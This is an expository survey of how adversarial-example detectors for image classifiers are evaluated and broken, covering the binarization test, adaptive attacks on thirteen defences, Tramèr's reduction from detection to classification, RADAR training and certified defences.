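When an attack fails, either the defence is robust or the attack is too weak to find the adversarial examples that exist. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022), proposed a way to tell. They modify the defence so that an adversarial example certainly exists, then check whether the attack finds it. For a detector, the test works roughly like this:

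1. Take a clean image and find an altered version, within the attack's budget, that the detector accepts.
2. Keep all the classifier's layers except the last. Train a new last layer that gives one label to the clean image and to slight random changes of it, and another label to the altered version from step 1.
3. Run the original attack on this new classifier, with the detector in place.

If the attack often fails in the test, its failure against the real defence is not evidence of robustness. Zimmermann and colleagues ran the test on 512 CIFAR-10 images and required an attack to succeed on at least 95% of them.

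An attack that ignores the detector might still pass the first test, because the detector may rarely raise an alarm on the new task. A second test therefore swaps the detector's two outputs, so the attack must find an altered image that the detector would normally flag. An attack that properly accounts for the detector should pass both tests.

The original evaluations of 11 of the 13 defences examined failed, including ML-LOO's. The attack from ML-LOO's evaluation succeeded on 26% of images in the first test and 63% in the second. A new attack, designed with the detector in mind, reached 99%. Against ML-LOO itself, with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and a 5% false-positive rate, the new attack cut robust accuracy from a reported 99% to below 12%. Robust accuracy is the share of images on which the attacker fails to get a wrong label past the detector.

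Zimmermann and colleagues say ML-LOO's original evaluation ignored the detector, but they do not mention the adaptive test in the conference paper. The 64% from that test would be a fairer starting point than 99%. The two attacks also had different limits. Changing every pixel value by 8 gives an L2 change of 1.74, compared with an average of 1.07 in Yang and colleagues' experiment, so part of the drop may come from larger changes. Even so, ML-LOO stopped fewer than one attack in eight at a limit that researchers commonly use for CIFAR-10.

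An evaluation can pass the test and still be flawed, as two were. In one, the attack was good but the researchers had given it the wrong labels. In the other, the test was too easy, since random changes found an adversarial example more than 75% of the time. The test would also need some adaptation for Argos, because Argos's generative model draws images of the original classes, while the new last layer has only two labels.

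### How other defences fared

*The Odds are Odd* (Roth and co-workers, 2019) detects adversarial examples by adding random noise to an image and measuring how much the classifier's raw scores change, on the assumption that the scores of clean images hardly change. Kiani and colleagues report that this method caught 99% of adversarial examples on CIFAR-10, and that a later attack by Hosseini and co-workers reduced that to less than 2%.

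Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), attacked the same detector and reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%. They explain that it had seemed effective because C&W and PGD examples both respond unusually to noise, though in opposite directions. C&W examples lie so close to the decision boundary that noise affects them more than it affects clean images, while PGD examples lie so far beyond it that noise affects them less. A detector that catches both kinds can still miss an example that responds to noise about as much as a clean image does. Bhusal and colleagues' finding that noise can disturb clean photographs more than attacked ones fits this explanation.

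The detector was one of thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues chose from three leading machine-learning conferences and circumvented. Another of the thirteen was a generative classifier that, like PixelDefend and Argos, uses likelihood. It computes a likelihood score for each class and rejects inputs with unusual scores. The researchers who proposed it had attacked all its components together and failed to fool it even with large changes to the inputs, but a simpler attack reduced its accuracy to 1%.

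These results are worrying because almost all the original papers had included adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of defence papers with such attacks grew from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Many researchers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence, without adapting it to their own defence. Tramèr and colleagues found no single attack that worked on every defence, and they conclude that nobody can automate this kind of evaluation.

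Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so the results do not give a general failure rate. They also say that some of the techniques may improve robustness in some form, but that the published tests could not show it.

Some detectors are added to a trained classifier to flag unfamiliar inputs rather than attacks. Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) examined 16 of them in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors*. In their summary table, only the Mahalanobis detector and a later variant of it are listed as even partially robust to attacks on the classifier. They did not test adaptive attacks, which they list as the last stage of a roadmap, and they do not consider resistance to such attacks the ultimate goal for this kind of detector. That is reasonable if the detector is meant to catch images from a new camera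 or of an unknown species, but it does not justify relying on the same detector for security.

### A detector that would also be a classifier

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gives a way to judge a detector's claimed robustness without waiting for someone to break it. Tramèr proves that a robust detector can be turned into a robust classifier, although the classifier is robust only to changes half as large and is far too slow to be practical.

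His definition treats the classifier and detector as one system, which either returns a label or rejects the input. The system is robust on a clean image *x* at distance ε if it gives *x* the correct label *y*, and if it either rejects every image within ε of *x* or labels it *y*. Now suppose that an attacker changes *x* by at most ε/2, producing x̂. The new classifier finds the correct label as follows:

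1. Run the system on x̂. If it returns a label, use that label. It must be *y*, because x̂ is within ε of *x*.
2. If the system rejects x̂, search all the images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the system accepts, and use the label it gives to that image.
3. The search cannot come up empty. The original image *x* is within ε/2 of x̂, and the system accepts it.
4. The search may find some other image instead. But that image is at most ε/2 from x̂, and x̂ is at most ε/2 from *x*, so it is at most ε from *x*. The system accepted it, so its label must be *y*.

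So if the original system was robust within ε on a clean image, the new classifier correctly classifies every attacked version of that image within ε/2. The same relationship holds for error-correcting codes. If a sender writes each digit three times, as 000 or 111, the receiver can detect up to two wrong digits but can correct only one.

Step 2 makes the method impractical, and Tramèr does not propose that anyone build this classifier. With ε at 8, the search covers changes of up to 4 in either direction, so each pixel value has nine possibilities. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so there are about 10²⁹³¹ images to check.

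### Using the result to judge a claim

The proof lets researchers compare claims about detection with claims about classification, where they have a much better idea of what is possible. Suppose a paper reports that a classifier with a detector is robust on 90% of CIFAR-10 images at 8/255. If so, there is also a classifier without a detector that is robust on 90% at 4/255, though it may be very slow. When Tramèr wrote, the best figure at that distance was about 79% for classifiers trained without extra data. Researchers would be suspicious of a paper that claimed 90% for a classifier, and he argues that they should be just as suspicious of the claim about the detector.

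Most detector papers do not report robustness in this form, so Tramèr estimates it from

robust error ≤ false-positive rate + share of attacks missed + classifier's ordinary error

He treats the results of fixed attacks as worst-case results, because the papers implicitly claim that they are. For 12 of the 14 detectors he examined, the results implied a classifier much more robust than the best known. The next table shows five of the 14. "Implied" is the robust accuracy that a detector's results imply at half its perturbation budget.

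| Detector | Data set | Detector's budget | Implied | Best known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LID | MNIST | L2, 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
| KD+BU | CIFAR-10 | L2, 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| Mahalanobis | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet | L2, 1.0 | 67% | 54% |
| *The Odds are Odd* | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 66% | 79% |

Argos was not among the 14, but the same calculation works for it. On CIFAR-10, it missed 1% of PGD examples at a budget of 8/255, with a 5% false-positive rate and a classifier that gets 5% of clean images wrong. Adding these gives a robust error of at most 11%, which implies 89% accuracy at 4/255. That would be ten percentage points above the best classifier Tramèr knew of, an unlikely result for a detector that mainly works by redrawing a few rows of pixels. With the 71% detection rate under adaptive attack, the error bound rises to 39% and the implied accuracy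 falls to a plausible 61%.

Tramèr's comparison can raise doubts about a claim but cannot confirm it. *The Odds are Odd* is one of only two detectors that the comparison does not mark as suspicious, and it is also the one that fell to 0%.

### What the reduction does not prove

Tramèr's theorem does not prove that robust detection is impossible or that any of the 12 claims is false. Each claim could in principle amount to an unnoticed breakthrough in classification. He argues against this by pointing out that most of the detectors are simple statistical tests and that many have since been broken.

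A more serious objection is that the theorem yields only an impossibly slow classifier, whose existence would be no surprise if unlimited computation made robustness easy. Tramèr admits that nobody knows whether it does, but he thinks the evidence suggests otherwise. Training on adversarial examples can already make a CIFAR-10 classifier robust on 100% of its training images, but this robustness does not carry over to new images, and the remedy seems to be more data. His construction uses no more data than the detector did. It also spends its extra computation only when it classifies an image, which is presumably less useful than unlimited computation during training.

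The theorem still allows detection to be easier than classification by a factor of two in distance. It also does not apply to a detector whose operator claims only that it is useful against fixed attacks.

The theorem does not cover adversarial patches, because step 4 adds two distances and patches do not add like distances. If an attacker puts a patch on the left of an image and the search then changes a patch on the right, the result differs from the original in two places, and a detector built for single patches has no guarantee for that case. Tramèr leaves open whether a similar result holds for patches, so this argument neither supports nor weakens the guarantee that sliding masks give.

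### Training the detector on adaptive attacks

One response to the record is to let the detector learn from informed attackers. Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024), in *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, do this with a method called RADAR. The classifier stays as it is. During training, an attack repeatedly looks for altered images that fool both the classifier and the current detector, and the detector then learns to flag them. In symbols, with δ for the change to the image and φ for the detector's weights, the training solves

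min over φ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ( classifier's loss + detector's loss ) ]

The attacker chooses δ to make both losses large, and training adjusts φ to make them small again. Since φ does not affect the classifier, only the detector can improve. Lapid and colleagues found that adding the two losses can work badly, because a change that helps with one goal may undo progress on the other. They used stronger published attacks designed to avoid this.

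They report a significant improvement in detecting adaptive attacks on CIFAR-10, SVHN and ImageNet, with six detector architectures and no loss of accuracy on clean images. The classifier's accuracy cannot fall, because nobody retrains it, but the operator still loses a usable answer with every false alarm.

RADAR is better than leaving informed attackers out of the test, but its protection depends on the attacks used in training. Tramèr and colleagues found that several defences trained on adversarial examples were weaker than expected because the training attack had missed examples that a stronger attack could find. The reduction also applies to Lapid and colleagues' detectors. If one of them caught nearly every possible attack within 8/255 and raised few false alarms, it would imply a classifier with record robustness at 4/255, so a claim to have built such a detector should face the same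 scrutiny as a claim to have built that classifier.

### What a guarantee costs

The alternative is to prove that no attack within a given distance can succeed. Tramèr compares two such certified defences for CIFAR-10. A classifier by Zhang and co-workers (2020) had a guaranteed accuracy of 39% at a distance of 4/255 and 33% at 8/255. A system with a detector, by Sheikholeslami and co-workers (2021), had 37% at 8/255 and 32% at 16/255. The theory predicts this close match between the classifier and the detector at twice the distance, but Tramèr cautions that the match means less here because extra computation can clearly help with certification. All four figures are far below the 90% or more that papers report for fixed attacks on the same data set.

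Tramèr also proves the converse of his main result, that a classifier robust at ε/2 yields a detector robust at ε. This detector rejects an input if the classifier gives any image within ε/2 of it a different label. Suppose the detector accepted an attacked image with a wrong label. The classifier would then give the same wrong label to every image within ε/2 of it, including the midpoint between the attacked image and the original. But the midpoint is also within ε/2 of the original, where the robust classifier gives the correct label, so the detector must reject the attacked image.

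The same rule rejects every clean image that lies within ε/2 of a decision boundary, so the detector's accuracy on clean images is only as high as the classifier's accuracy under attack. Zhang and colleagues' margin-based detector has a similar problem, which is why it flagged so many clean CIFAR-10 images. An informed attacker could also look for images where this detector underestimates how quickly the classifier's scores can change.
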